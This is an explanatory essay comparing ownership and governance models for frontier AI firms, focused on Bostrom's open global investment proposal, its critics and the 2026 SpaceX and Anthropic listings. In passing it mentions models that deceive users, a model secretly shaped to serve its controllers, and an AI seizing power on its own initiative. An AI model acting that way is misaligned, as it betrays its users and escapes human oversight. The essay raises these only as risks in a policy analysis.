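# Who should own frontier AI firms: broad shareholding, shared investment and state control compared

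## What it means to own and control a frontier AI firm

A frontier AI firm develops AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese examples include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several of these firms aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If one of them succeeds, its owners could have a claim on a large part of the world economy, and its home government would have strong reasons to want to control it.

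People disagree about who should own frontier AI firms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let investors from almost any country buy shares. Others would have one government run the work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, or have several governments share it by treaty. Meanwhile, some firms have already begun selling shares to the public. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, did so in June 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. Anthropic expects to raise about $117 billion after fees, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may list in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

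### Five kinds of power

A shareholder holds a few specific rights over a company, and other people hold other rights over it.

Cash-flow rights are a shareholder's claim on the firm's profits and value. Voting rights are the power to elect directors and approve major decisions, such as a merger. In the simplest companies, each share carries one vote, but a company's charter, its founding legal document, can create share classes with different mixes of cash-flow and voting rights. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% after the November offering, by Zinner's figures, but neither stake carried a vote on general matters.

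A charter can also give the right to pick directors to a body with no money in the firm, rather than leaving it to a shareholder vote. Anthropic has done this with a trust. OpenAI gives the same right to a nonprofit foundation, which owns shares, but far fewer than half of them.

Lenders and suppliers can influence a frontier firm through their contract rights without owning any of it. Frontier firms buy or rent enormous amounts of computing, often on credit. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its xAI division, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, and the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. This gives SpaceX leverage that a list of Anthropic's shareholders would not show.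 Anthropic also has leverage over SpaceX, because the contract is worth $15 billion a year to SpaceX, whose entire revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion.

One company sometimes holds several of these powers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment blog capefearadvisors, estimates that close to half of the $34 billion of costs in one set of OpenAI accounts went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a large shareholder. Zinner cautions that Anthropic's suppliers having such rights does not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure the company.

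The state's legal powers come from legislation, so they don't require a stake either. Bostrom lists the American ones. A committee on foreign investment can block a foreign buyer or restrict its votes and its access to information. The Defense Production Act lets the president make a firm accept and prioritize government orders. Export rules limit which technology foreigners may see. A government is also a customer and can stop buying. In 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over the company's terms of service (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). The Pentagon also blacklisted the firm. In August a judge found that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the administration and ordered the Pentagon to rescind it, according to The Information's *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to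 Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The state therefore has considerable power over a firm it does not own, but courts can limit that power.

Larch, an invented firm with 1,000 shares, shows how widely the five can diverge. The founder holds 200 shares with ten votes each, outside investors hold 500 with one vote each, and a cloud company holds 300 with no votes.

| Party | Profits | Votes | Directors chosen | Other hold on Larch |
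|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 20% | 80% | 2 of 5 | Runs the firm day to day |
| Outside investors | 50% | 20% | None in practice | Can sell their shares |
| Cloud company | 30% | 0% | None | Rents Larch its computers |
| Foundation | 0% | 0% | 3 of 5 | None |
| Bank | 0% | 0% | None | Loan with a minimum-cash condition |
| Government | 0% | 0% | None | Legislation, orders, export rules |

Suppose Larch earns $100 million and pays it all out. The investors get $50 million, the cloud company $30 million and the founder $20 million. At the annual meeting, the founder outvotes everyone else and fills the two seats open to election. But when he wants to release a model that the foundation's three directors think is dangerous, they vote against the release and block it.

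The next year, sales are lower than expected and Larch's cash falls below the minimum in its loan agreement, so the bank can demand its money back. Larch cannot pay, and the bank instead takes enough new shares to become the largest owner. Every other owner now holds a smaller percentage of the firm, which is called dilution. The cloud company could have caused the same crisis a year earlier by ending the rental. If the bank tries to sell its shares to a foreign buyer, the government can forbid the sale.

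Lenders can gain control of a company when it runs short of cash. In early 2025, MPower Financing, an American student-loan company, was about to breach the minimum-cash terms of its debts. Two of its existing lenders provided new money on terms that let them raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85% (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Frontier AI firms have far larger obligations. According to Zinner, Anthropic alone has about $900 billion in obligations, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and spread over many years.

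### What directors do, and for whom

Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than managing the company themselves. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the biggest transactions and oversees risk. Boards do much of their work in committees. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ten directors who stand for election every year, with separate committees for audit, pay, nominations and, since October 2025, risk and compliance, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

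A board can have legal authority under a company's charter and still be unable to enforce a decision that staff and funders won't accept. OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

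Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law largely determines their directors' duties. Directors must inform themselves before they decide, and must not put their own interests first. They must pursue the company's long-run value for its shareholders, and may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. When control of the company is up for sale, their duty narrows to seeking the best price reasonably available, under a 1986 ruling in a case about the cosmetics company Revlon.

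In ordinary times, directors have considerable latitude because courts rarely second-guess an informed and disinterested business decision. Bostrom makes the same point about ordinary boards. Directors of a conventional AI company could justify delaying a dangerous model by arguing that a disaster would ruin the firm. Their legal position would be much weaker if they admitted that the delay would cost shareholders money and that they were doing it for humanity.

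A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, removes that difficulty. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit named in the charter. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company take this form. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

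The MPower financing led to a Delaware court's first written ruling on what this means when control changes hands, since MPower was also a public benefit corporation. Some shareholders sued, arguing that a committee of directors had not looked hard enough for better terms. The court dismissed the case in July 2026. Greco and Guarnera explain that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest price to the exclusion of everything else, and that the statute protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its treatment of their financial interests. The court left open whether stricter review might sometimes apply.

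Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, so a citizen harmed by a reckless release cannot use this statute against them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Going public therefore greatly lowers the threshold for a large company. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, about 22,500 shares would be enough. OpenAI is unlisted, and OpenAI's *Our structure* values a 26% stake at about $130 billion as of October 2025, so shareholders would need about $10 billion worth of shares to sue.

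Bostrom counts lawsuits over a neglected mission among the ways foreign governments could influence an American AGI company. Under Delaware's rules, a government could sue only after buying shares. That is cheap enough in a listed company, but the government would then face the same lenient standard under which the MPower plaintiffs lost. Shareholders are also the people least likely to object that a company put profit ahead of its mission. Delaware requires the company to report on its public benefit at least every two years, including its objectives, its standards for measuring progress and an assessment of its success, but the report must go only to shareholders unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The public benefit form therefore does little to make reluctant directors choose the mission over profit, though it protects those who do.

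### The range of models

Combining the five powers in different ways gives seven broad models:

- Founder-controlled: the founders keep most of the votes, however little of the capital they own.
- Widely held: votes lie scattered among many people and funds, and no single holder can decide an election, as at Microsoft.
- Nonprofit-controlled: a charitable body appoints the directors of a profit-making company.
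- Trust-controlled: independent trustees with no financial interest choose most of the directors.
- Partly state-owned: a government or public fund holds shares beside private investors. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that an American public fund receive half the shares of the big AI companies.
- Multi-government: several states own the project and vote in it by treaty, as they once did in the satellite organization Intelsat.
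- State-run: one government owns or directs the work, as in the Manhattan Project.

As of mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier AI effort run by a national government or an international organization, so the evidence for the last two models comes from other industries. Some firms also fit more than one category. Anthropic, for example, is trust-controlled in terms of its board but founder-controlled in terms of the general vote.

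The table below shows the two powers that matter most for day-to-day control at the leading developers as of December 2026. The rows for American listed companies are fairly reliable because these companies must publish their voting arrangements. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Elon Musk's share of the votes after the company's share offering at about 82.4%. For Alphabet, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal posted by an investor network, reported that Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the stock. Their share of the votes was still slightly above half in 2026. OpenAI's percentages are for equity and date from October 2025.

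| Developer | Who holds most votes | Who picks the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No majority holder; Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26% | OpenAI Foundation, every seat |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% | Trust, four of seven seats; founders' vote decides three |
| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin together, just over half | Shareholders, so Page and Brin if they agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg |
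| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, about 82% | Musk |
| Alibaba | No majority holder | A partnership of senior managers nominates up to a simple majority; shareholders vote |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | In effect Liang |
| Moonshot | Founders and private investors; split not public | Not public |

The rows for the Chinese firms are less certain. Alibaba's reflects rules in place since its 2014 listing in New York. DeepSeek's is based on company records that journalists examined in 2025, and later investment may have changed its ownership.

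### Three tests for comparing them

Bostrom lists about a dozen things people want from AGI governance, including democratic oversight, national security, fair sharing of benefits, dynamism and safety. He concedes that no structure can deliver them all. Most fit under three headings.

Legitimacy covers who has a say, who benefits, and whether anyone can check the people in charge. An ownership arrangement can provide one of these without the others. Buyers of Anthropic's public shares benefit if the company does well, but the company's filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A yearly payment to every citizen would likewise spread the benefit without changing who has a say. There is a check on power only if some person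 or body outside the ruling group can overrule or remove it.

The security test starts with theft. The main target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them has the model. The test also covers sabotage by insiders or foreign states, and whether a country can rely on the technology for its own defense. It includes rivalry between states too, because a country shut out of one project has more reason to race it, spy on it or attack it.

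Efficiency covers capital, speed, cost and quality. Capital comes first because the sums are so large. By Zinner's figures, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, and an owner that cannot raise money on that scale will not stay at the frontier for long. Speed means how fast a firm can decide and act, including how fast it can halt a release. Safety counts as part of quality. A model that arrives early and cheaply but deceives its users or helps someone build a weapon is a bad product, and an ownership structure that tends to produce such models is inefficient even if its shareholders profit.

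## Bostrom's open global investment model as a starting design

Bostrom's open global investment model, set out in a 2025 working paper, is the fullest written design for a broadly owned AGI developer. Under this model, companies would build AGI with money from investors all over the world. The government of their home country would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies.

Bostrom describes the open global investment model as "basically the status quo", or more precisely as an ideal that the status quo partly approximates. He is not strongly convinced that it is the best option. He wrote it up so that people could compare it with better-known ideas, such as a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project or a joint laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center. He intends it only for the years before full superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any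 human, and expects governance to need rethinking after that.

Bostrom published the first version in July 2025. Version 1.11 appeared in late August on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, with a new appendix comparing property law with treaties. Much of the public debate about the model is in the comments there, including Bostrom's replies to critics. Xiaohu Zhu published a Chinese translation of version 1.10, *开放式全球投资作为AGI的治理模式*, in October.

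### AGI Corp

Bostrom illustrates the model with a hypothetical publicly traded American company, AGI Corp, which may be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation. It designs its initial public offering to spread shares among a large number of people. Individuals in the United States and abroad buy shares, as do sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned funds that invest for the public.

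Every share earns part of the profits, but the number of votes depends on the share's class. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Some class C shares could go to founders.

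Bostrom says that these numbers are only illustrations and that he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. Still, 1,000 to 1 is an extreme ratio. If AGI Corp had only class A and class C shares, the class C holders could outvote everyone else with just over 0.1% of the stock, and with 1% they would have about 91% of the votes.

Foreign governments and their citizens may buy shares, and Bostrom wants to encourage even rivals of the United States to do so, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. If China bought 20% of the company in class A shares, and class C made up 1% of the stock, China would receive a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. It could gain more influence only by joining the framework. Bostrom suggests that the United States might also offer class C shares to countries that help it restrict exports of AI chips, but China could hardly gain votes that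 way, since it is the main target of those restrictions.

Ideally, charities and other independent bodies with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant part of AGI Corp. Some might hold shares before the listing, and others could buy them on the market. Charities, religious organizations and governments could also hold shares for people too poor to invest, and consult those people on how to vote. The board would meet more often and have more resources for internal oversight than a typical large company's board.

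AGI Corp must obey its host country's law. The American government could forbid it to release an unsafe product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff to guard against spies. Bostrom leaves the content of the safety rules to others, but he doubts that ordinary rulemaking could keep up if AI advanced very fast. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field. The company might therefore need regular meetings with a task force of senior officials, government representatives on its premises, or a permanent oversight board. However, closer government involvement will make investors more worried that the government means to take over the company.

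AGI Corp would have several protections against expropriation, meaning a government taking the owners' property or its value. It would use legal devices borrowed from multinational companies in unstable countries. Political leaders would pledge at the start, and again from time to time, not to nationalize it or impose confiscatory taxes. It would also place many of its data centers abroad, so that no single government could seize everything. Bostrom adds that it should do this only as far as security allows, and the limit could be tight, because the model weights could be stolen from any extra site that holds them.

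### One firm or many

In the one-firm version of the model, governments help AGI Corp reach AGI first, with a wide lead. They might give it subsidies and tax breaks, or make it harder for competitors to get advanced chips. AGI Corp could also buy its competitors, and the United States could agree not to enforce antitrust law against the purchases. If some competitors refused to sell, the government could require a license to develop AGI and issue only one.

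A version of the model with many firms leaves out the special help and the buying-up of competitors. It keeps the other features and is close to today's industry.

Bostrom stays neutral between a single AGI firm and several competing ones because the better choice depends on where the main danger lies. If AGI is much like earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, and customers would get some of the gains that a monopoly would keep for its shareholders. But if a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, the leading developer may need to pause while its staff test new safeguards. A firm with competitors close behind loses its lead by pausing, and if it refuses to sell a harmful product, another firm may sell it instead. Broad ownership is possible either way, since an investor who cannot tell which firm will win can buy shares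 in all of them.

The many-firm version would be easier to reach than the single-champion version. Bostrom counts on support from the companies that already lead the field, and nearly all of them would lose from a policy of backing one champion and suppressing the rest. His argument that the model is realistic therefore mainly supports the many-firm version. But that version gives the leading firm no extra room to slow down, so safety depends much more on the host government's rules.

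### Three reasons for the model

Bostrom argues that property law is old, tested and entrenched, whereas a special body for governing AGI would be new. He uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate the weakness of agreements between governments. Britain took part under written agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill in 1943 and 1944, which promised full cooperation after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology, and the British had to develop their own bomb at great expense. Even a Senate-ratified treaty gives other countries little protection in American courts, because a later act of Congress can override it. Shareholders have a stronger claim because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign owners can sue to enforce this.

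Monetary compensation may not be enough, however, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. The American military took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this had been an illegal taking and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused ever since because they want the land. A foreign government that bought into AGI Corp for a say in how AGI is built could be in a similar position, since a court might award it the value of its shares without restoring its influence.

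Bostrom's political argument is that broad ownership gives powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement. American defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories over important electoral districts. An AGI company would probably employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for unemployment, so Bostrom thinks it would need wider support. If politicians, business leaders and pension funds own its shares, they stand to lose if a government seizes it. Foreign owners would have a similar motive, since a rival state that profits from AGI Corp's success has less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom also uses a calculation of global inequality to argue that the gains would be less unequal than under a project owned by the United States alone.

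Bostrom expects share ownership to have only a modest effect on rivals. He writes that it is "certainly not enough" at present to make them abandon their own AGI projects, partly because the United States might refuse to sell them the technology. He still sees reasons for broad ownership, even though AGI might make its owners so rich that a minute stake would cover almost any need. A single owner of 1,000 galaxies could then provide for everyone alive by giving away 0.1%. But such riches may never arrive, and a government deciding today whether to race would be more reassured by owning shares than by the prospect of a stranger's generosity.

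The same financial motive could weaken safety rules, which Bostrom relies on the host government to write. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone who invests in a leading AI company and then lobbies for strict regulation stands to lose a lot of money. If lawmakers and their donors owned shares in AGI Corp, they would have reason to resist a seizure, but also any rule that lowered the share price.

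Bostrom's practical argument is that the model requires little that is new. Private investors would supply most of the money, and existing companies and their owners could keep what they have. In *Open Global Investment*, written for the AI risk website aisafety.info, Algon (2025) estimates that the model would take months to set up, whereas a project like the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat would take years. The estimate is rough, but it seems right that the model would be faster, because states would need long negotiations before any work began, while AI companies already have staff, computers and investors.

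### Objections and replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that the model would legitimize a huge windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who he thinks have made a catastrophe more likely. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, at a valuation of $1 billion, because he did not want to signal that founding another AI company was a good idea. Anthropic was worth more than $1.3 trillion after its listing (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

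Bostrom replied that the economy does not generally reward people according to their effect on existential risk. He argued for a presumption against confiscating money afterwards from people who invested under the existing rules, and said that praise or blame may be a better response. He added that his model leaves room for higher taxes, though not for rates close to 100%. One example he gave was an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP (roughly $300 billion in the United States). A founder with a gain of $500 billion would owe about $20 billion more under the lower threshold and nothing extra under the higher one.

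Dai also worried about incentives, and Bostrom's presumption does not settle that worry. It protects people who have already invested but gives no reason to promise the same reward to someone who founds a reckless company next year. Another commenter suggested making AI companies liable for the harm they cause and requiring them to carry insurance, which would change the rewards for future conduct without taking anything back.

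Another critic said that Bostrom had not seriously discussed why people dislike the status quo. The critic argued that those who direct a company often benefit from it more than its other shareholders do, and that with AGI the benefit may not be money. Such people might shape a superintelligence to serve themselves at everyone else's expense. Bostrom answered that government officials, university department heads and charity executives misuse their positions too, so the objection would count against his model only if the problem were worse in companies. He doubted that academic research on corruption could settle the matter, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge. He also noted that under his model the company and the government might each be able to veto a dangerous system.

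This answer is reasonable for embezzlement, which happens in every kind of organization, but less convincing for a secretly manipulated model. A claim on profits would not protect shareholders against that, and if ownership is spread very widely, perhaps no single owner would have enough at stake to watch the managers closely.

The critic also proposed restricting harmful ways of making money from AI and offering large public contracts and prizes for useful ones. Bostrom said that his model could accommodate both. The critic replied that a policy that costs governments a great deal and angers the companies loses two advantages Bostrom claims for his model, private funding and the companies' consent. Bostrom answered that governments need not spend the money, and that companies would still prefer public investment to nationalization or closure. But the critic has a point, because higher taxes,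 strict liability and tough safety rules would each make the model harder to introduce, even though they are compatible with it, and ease of introduction is one of the main reasons to choose it.

Bostrom calls the model geographically neutral, but its appeal depends on reliable property law. A commenter pointed out that Chinese law protects investors less well and that the Communist Party interferes more in companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition be one in which foreign investors did have reasonable protection. The weakness of Chinese law therefore makes that version less likely, but not less desirable. However, realism is one of his three reasons for the model, so a low probability counts against the Chinese version. For now, the design is one for the United States or countries with similar courts.

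Some readers also doubted the American government's promises. According to Algon, Bostrom replied that investors still buy American bonds and other financial assets in large amounts, so they must expect the country to honor its financial commitments. Demand for these assets is weak evidence here, because defaulting on its debts would hurt the United States badly and gain it little, whereas seizing the leading AGI company might give it a decisive military advantage.

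Other critics wanted AGI development stopped altogether. Bostrom agreed that his model would not suit that goal. He also conceded that it does not particularly address the danger of an AI trying to take power on its own initiative, which he considers common to every model for developing AGI.

### What the 2026 listings changed

In mid-2025 Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not. Bostrom explained that these three could still raise enough from private investors and had good reasons to avoid the stock market. A listed company must disclose information that competitors can use, and activist shareholders may attack it. Complying with the rules for listed companies might cost $100 million a year, which is little for companies of this size. Managers might also struggle to justify to financial analysts giving up billions in profit because their models could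 be conscious. But Bostrom expected few private investors to be able to meet the companies' needs as these rose into the hundreds of billions of dollars. He suggested several share classes and the public benefit form to make a listing acceptable to founders.

Much of this soon happened. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI said in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic listed as a public benefit corporation with five classes of shares.

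The listings came closest to Bostrom's AGI Corp in making shares publicly tradable. Before them, an ordinary saver could own part of Anthropic only indirectly, for example through shares in Amazon or Google. Now anyone with access to an American brokerage can buy the stock. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains that many people may come to own some without choosing to, since index funds and workplace retirement plans could soon hold it.

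Anthropic's IPO was much narrower than the sale Bostrom has in mind. Small investors in the United States and other countries received less than 20% of the shares on offer, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). With 980 million shares on sale at $83, they paid less than $16.3 billion in total. That bought at most about 1% of the company, based on the press estimate of $1.5 trillion that Vonk cites for its value. Anthropic raised more, $26 billion, in a private placement alongside the offering. People who missed the offering had to buy on the market, where the first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, though the price soon fell back.

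The listings spread share ownership but not voting power. Bostrom would like many investors to have real votes, with extra votes for those from countries that accept common safety rules. At both SpaceX and Anthropic, founders hold the majority of votes on general matters, so a foreign government that bought stock on the market would share in the profits but could not outvote them. The listings also did not create any charitable stake comparable to the OpenAI Foundation's, which predates them.

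They also pushed the industry further toward the many-firm version. Anthropic and SpaceX now have far more money to compete with, and a company trying to become AGI Corp would have to buy them at market prices. SpaceX was worth $1.765 trillion when it listed, according to AllMind.

Even if AI companies list their shares, Bostrom's design needs promises that only the American government can make. It would have to promise not to seize the companies and to let rival states invest in them. In 2026 its treatment of Anthropic, which the Pentagon blacklisted, was closer to what Bostrom wants to rule out. A court ruled against the blacklisting, which gives some support to his confidence in American courts. But that ruling protected an American firm, and a Chinese state fund trying to keep its shares in Anthropic would have a much harder case.

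## Choosing who may buy shares and how many votes each carries

A Chinese state fund is the hardest case for anyone deciding who may own an AI company, but savers, pension funds, employees, suppliers and friendly governments may also want shares. The number of votes each share carries then determines whether the permitted owners have any say.

### Savers and the funds that invest for them

SpaceX tried unusually hard to sell shares to retail investors, people who buy for themselves through a brokerage account. Most companies going public offer these investors 5% to 10% of the shares, but SpaceX planned for up to 30%, according to *SpaceX wants regular investors to help its stock launch* (Choe, 2026). The broker Fidelity accepted customers with as little as $2,000 in their accounts, though it had required $100,000 or more for other offerings. Retail investors around the world eventually received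 about 20% of the offering, as The Business Times (2026) reported in *SpaceX investors at US retail brokers got at least one IPO share*.

Investors in only some countries had this chance. Under SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), retail investors in Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and three Nordic countries could together buy up to a tenth of the base offering. SpaceX also made public offerings in the United States, Canada, Britain, Switzerland, Australia and Japan. Japanese retail investors bought $2.2 billion of shares, according to *SpaceX raises $75B in largest IPO ever, Japan gets $2.2B* (Dina, 2026). SpaceX made no public offering in China, India, Africa or Latin America, where ordinary savers had to wait until the shares were trading and find a broker who would serve them.

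Retail investors received about a fifth of SpaceX's base offering, roughly 111 million of 556 million shares. The company had about 13.1 billion shares after the sale, so this gave them about 0.85% of the company. It gave them only about 0.17% of the votes, because insiders' shares carry ten votes each.

New shares are not always a good investment either. Choe cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that the typical newly listed stock rose 7% on its first day between 1980 and 2025. Over the next five years, such stocks lagged those of similar-sized companies by an average of 3.6% a year. If that gap compounds, someone who bought after the first day would end up about 17% behind an investor in the similar-sized companies.

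Most savers own shares through pension funds and index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, so its managers must hold a stock even if they dislike the company's voting rules. The managers also cast the votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest American index-fund managers, together hold around a fifth of a typical large American company for many millions of people. They have begun letting some clients choose among voting policies, but their own staff still cast most of the votes.

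This gives savers a more organized voice than they would have alone, but the managers have little reason to use it vigorously. When a manager spends money to improve a company, nearly all the gain goes to the manager's clients and to competing funds. However, a fund that owns every leading AI company has less reason to care which one wins and more reason to avoid a disaster that would hurt the whole market. Its votes matter only where outside shareholders can win. If the three managers held a fifth of SpaceX's one-vote shares, they would have about 2.3% of the total vote.

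Pension funds can refuse to buy shares, but that gives them little leverage when other buyers are eager. Before SpaceX published its plans, the Californian public pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials wrote to the company, objecting to about half a dozen governance rules reported in the press. The registration statement included all of those rules, according to Fortune (2026).

### Employees and suppliers

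Companies give employees shares to attract them and to make them care about the firm's success. SpaceX's staff can buy stock at a discount of up to 15%, within a yearly limit of $25,000. But employee ownership can also make it harder for a board to act against the firm's commercial interests. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The firing put that sale at risk, which was one reason the employees revolted.

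Suppliers who own shares in a firm have mixed motives, because they earn money from its spending as well as its profits. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, runs the investment firm Valor, whose funds own 6.7% of SpaceX's one-vote shares. Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion over their lives, based on figures in SpaceX's registration statement. Valor benefits as a shareholder if xAI pays less for equipment, but benefits more directly as a lessor if xAI pays more. SpaceX has therefore told its audit committee to review such transactions.

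Anthropic dealt with the same problem by giving Amazon and Google non-voting shares. Lichtenberg explains that these become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A supplier can therefore sell its shares at full market value without ever voting on the decisions of the company it supplies.

### Foreign governments and other foreign owners

Sovereign wealth funds have already invested in most of the leading American labs. Singapore's GIC and Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's 2025 fundraising. GIC helped lead another round in early 2026, joined by MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. MGX has invested in OpenAI since 2024. MGX and funds from Qatar and Oman also bought into xAI, whose investors received SpaceX shares when SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. Norway's fund owns more than 1% of both Alphabet and Meta.

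Most of these stakes appear to be small. SpaceX had to name every holder of more than 5% of any class of voting shares, and its May 2026 list included no sovereign funds. Private companies do not have to publish such a list, so the size of a fund's stake in OpenAI, for example, is hard to establish.

A private company can also choose its investors to some extent. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares, which carried no votes. By 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was telling staff that the firm would seek money from Gulf states, although this would enrich authoritarian rulers. A listed company has much less choice, because anyone with a suitable broker can buy its shares without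 its approval.

The main American safeguard is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to non-public technical information. A frontier AI firm could easily count as such a company, if only because its users' conversations contain personal data.

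CFIUS can approve a deal, attach conditions or recommend that the president block it. It can also start a review after the purchase, and the president can order the investor to sell. In 2020, for example, a Chinese company sold the dating app Grindr under pressure from CFIUS, several years after buying it. A foreign investor that reports its purchase and gets approval is generally safe from a second review.

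Purely passive investors face lighter rules. An investor who buys 10% or less of a company's voting shares and has no plan to influence the company is not usually treated as taking control. A foreign fund could therefore hold a small stake in Anthropic or SpaceX through the stock market without much trouble. But the 20% stake that Bostrom would allow China is well above that level and would almost certainly lead to a review if the shares carried votes.

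Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell. This would conflict with the president's current powers, so Congress would probably have to change the law to make the promise dependable. A more modest version is for CFIUS to approve certain funds in advance, on condition that they remain passive. American rules already partly do this, since many investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from the rules on smaller investments. Bostrom's idea of reserving high-vote shares for countries that accept common safety rules would also divide investors by nationality, but on different grounds.

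Caps on foreign ownership are another option. American law lets foreigners hold no more than 25% of an airline's votes, although it allows some of them to own more of the stock. Bostrom's proposed cap applies to each country separately, so five countries could together own an entire company. Keeping control at home would require a cap on all foreign votes combined. Either kind of cap is hard to enforce, because a state can buy through funds registered elsewhere and brokers hold most shares in their own names. The company would need the right to find out who the real owners are and to suspend the votes on any shares above the cap.

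Owning shares does not give anyone access to model weights. A shareholder who buys on the market sees the company's public reports and can ask a court for certain records, but has no right to enter a laboratory. A private investor who negotiates for confidential reports or a seat at board meetings poses a greater danger. Ownership rules can bar foreign states from such arrangements while still letting them share the profits. Companies doing classified work must already limit foreign influence in this way, and SpaceX reports that some of its government contracts may require such measures.

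### Counting the votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company, all in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. If the total number of shares is 1, the founder has *ke* votes and the others have 1 − *e*. The founder's fraction of the votes is therefore:

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

If a founder owns a fraction *e* of the company in shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has a majority of the votes when *ke* > 1 − *e*, or *e* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the company, or 9.1%.

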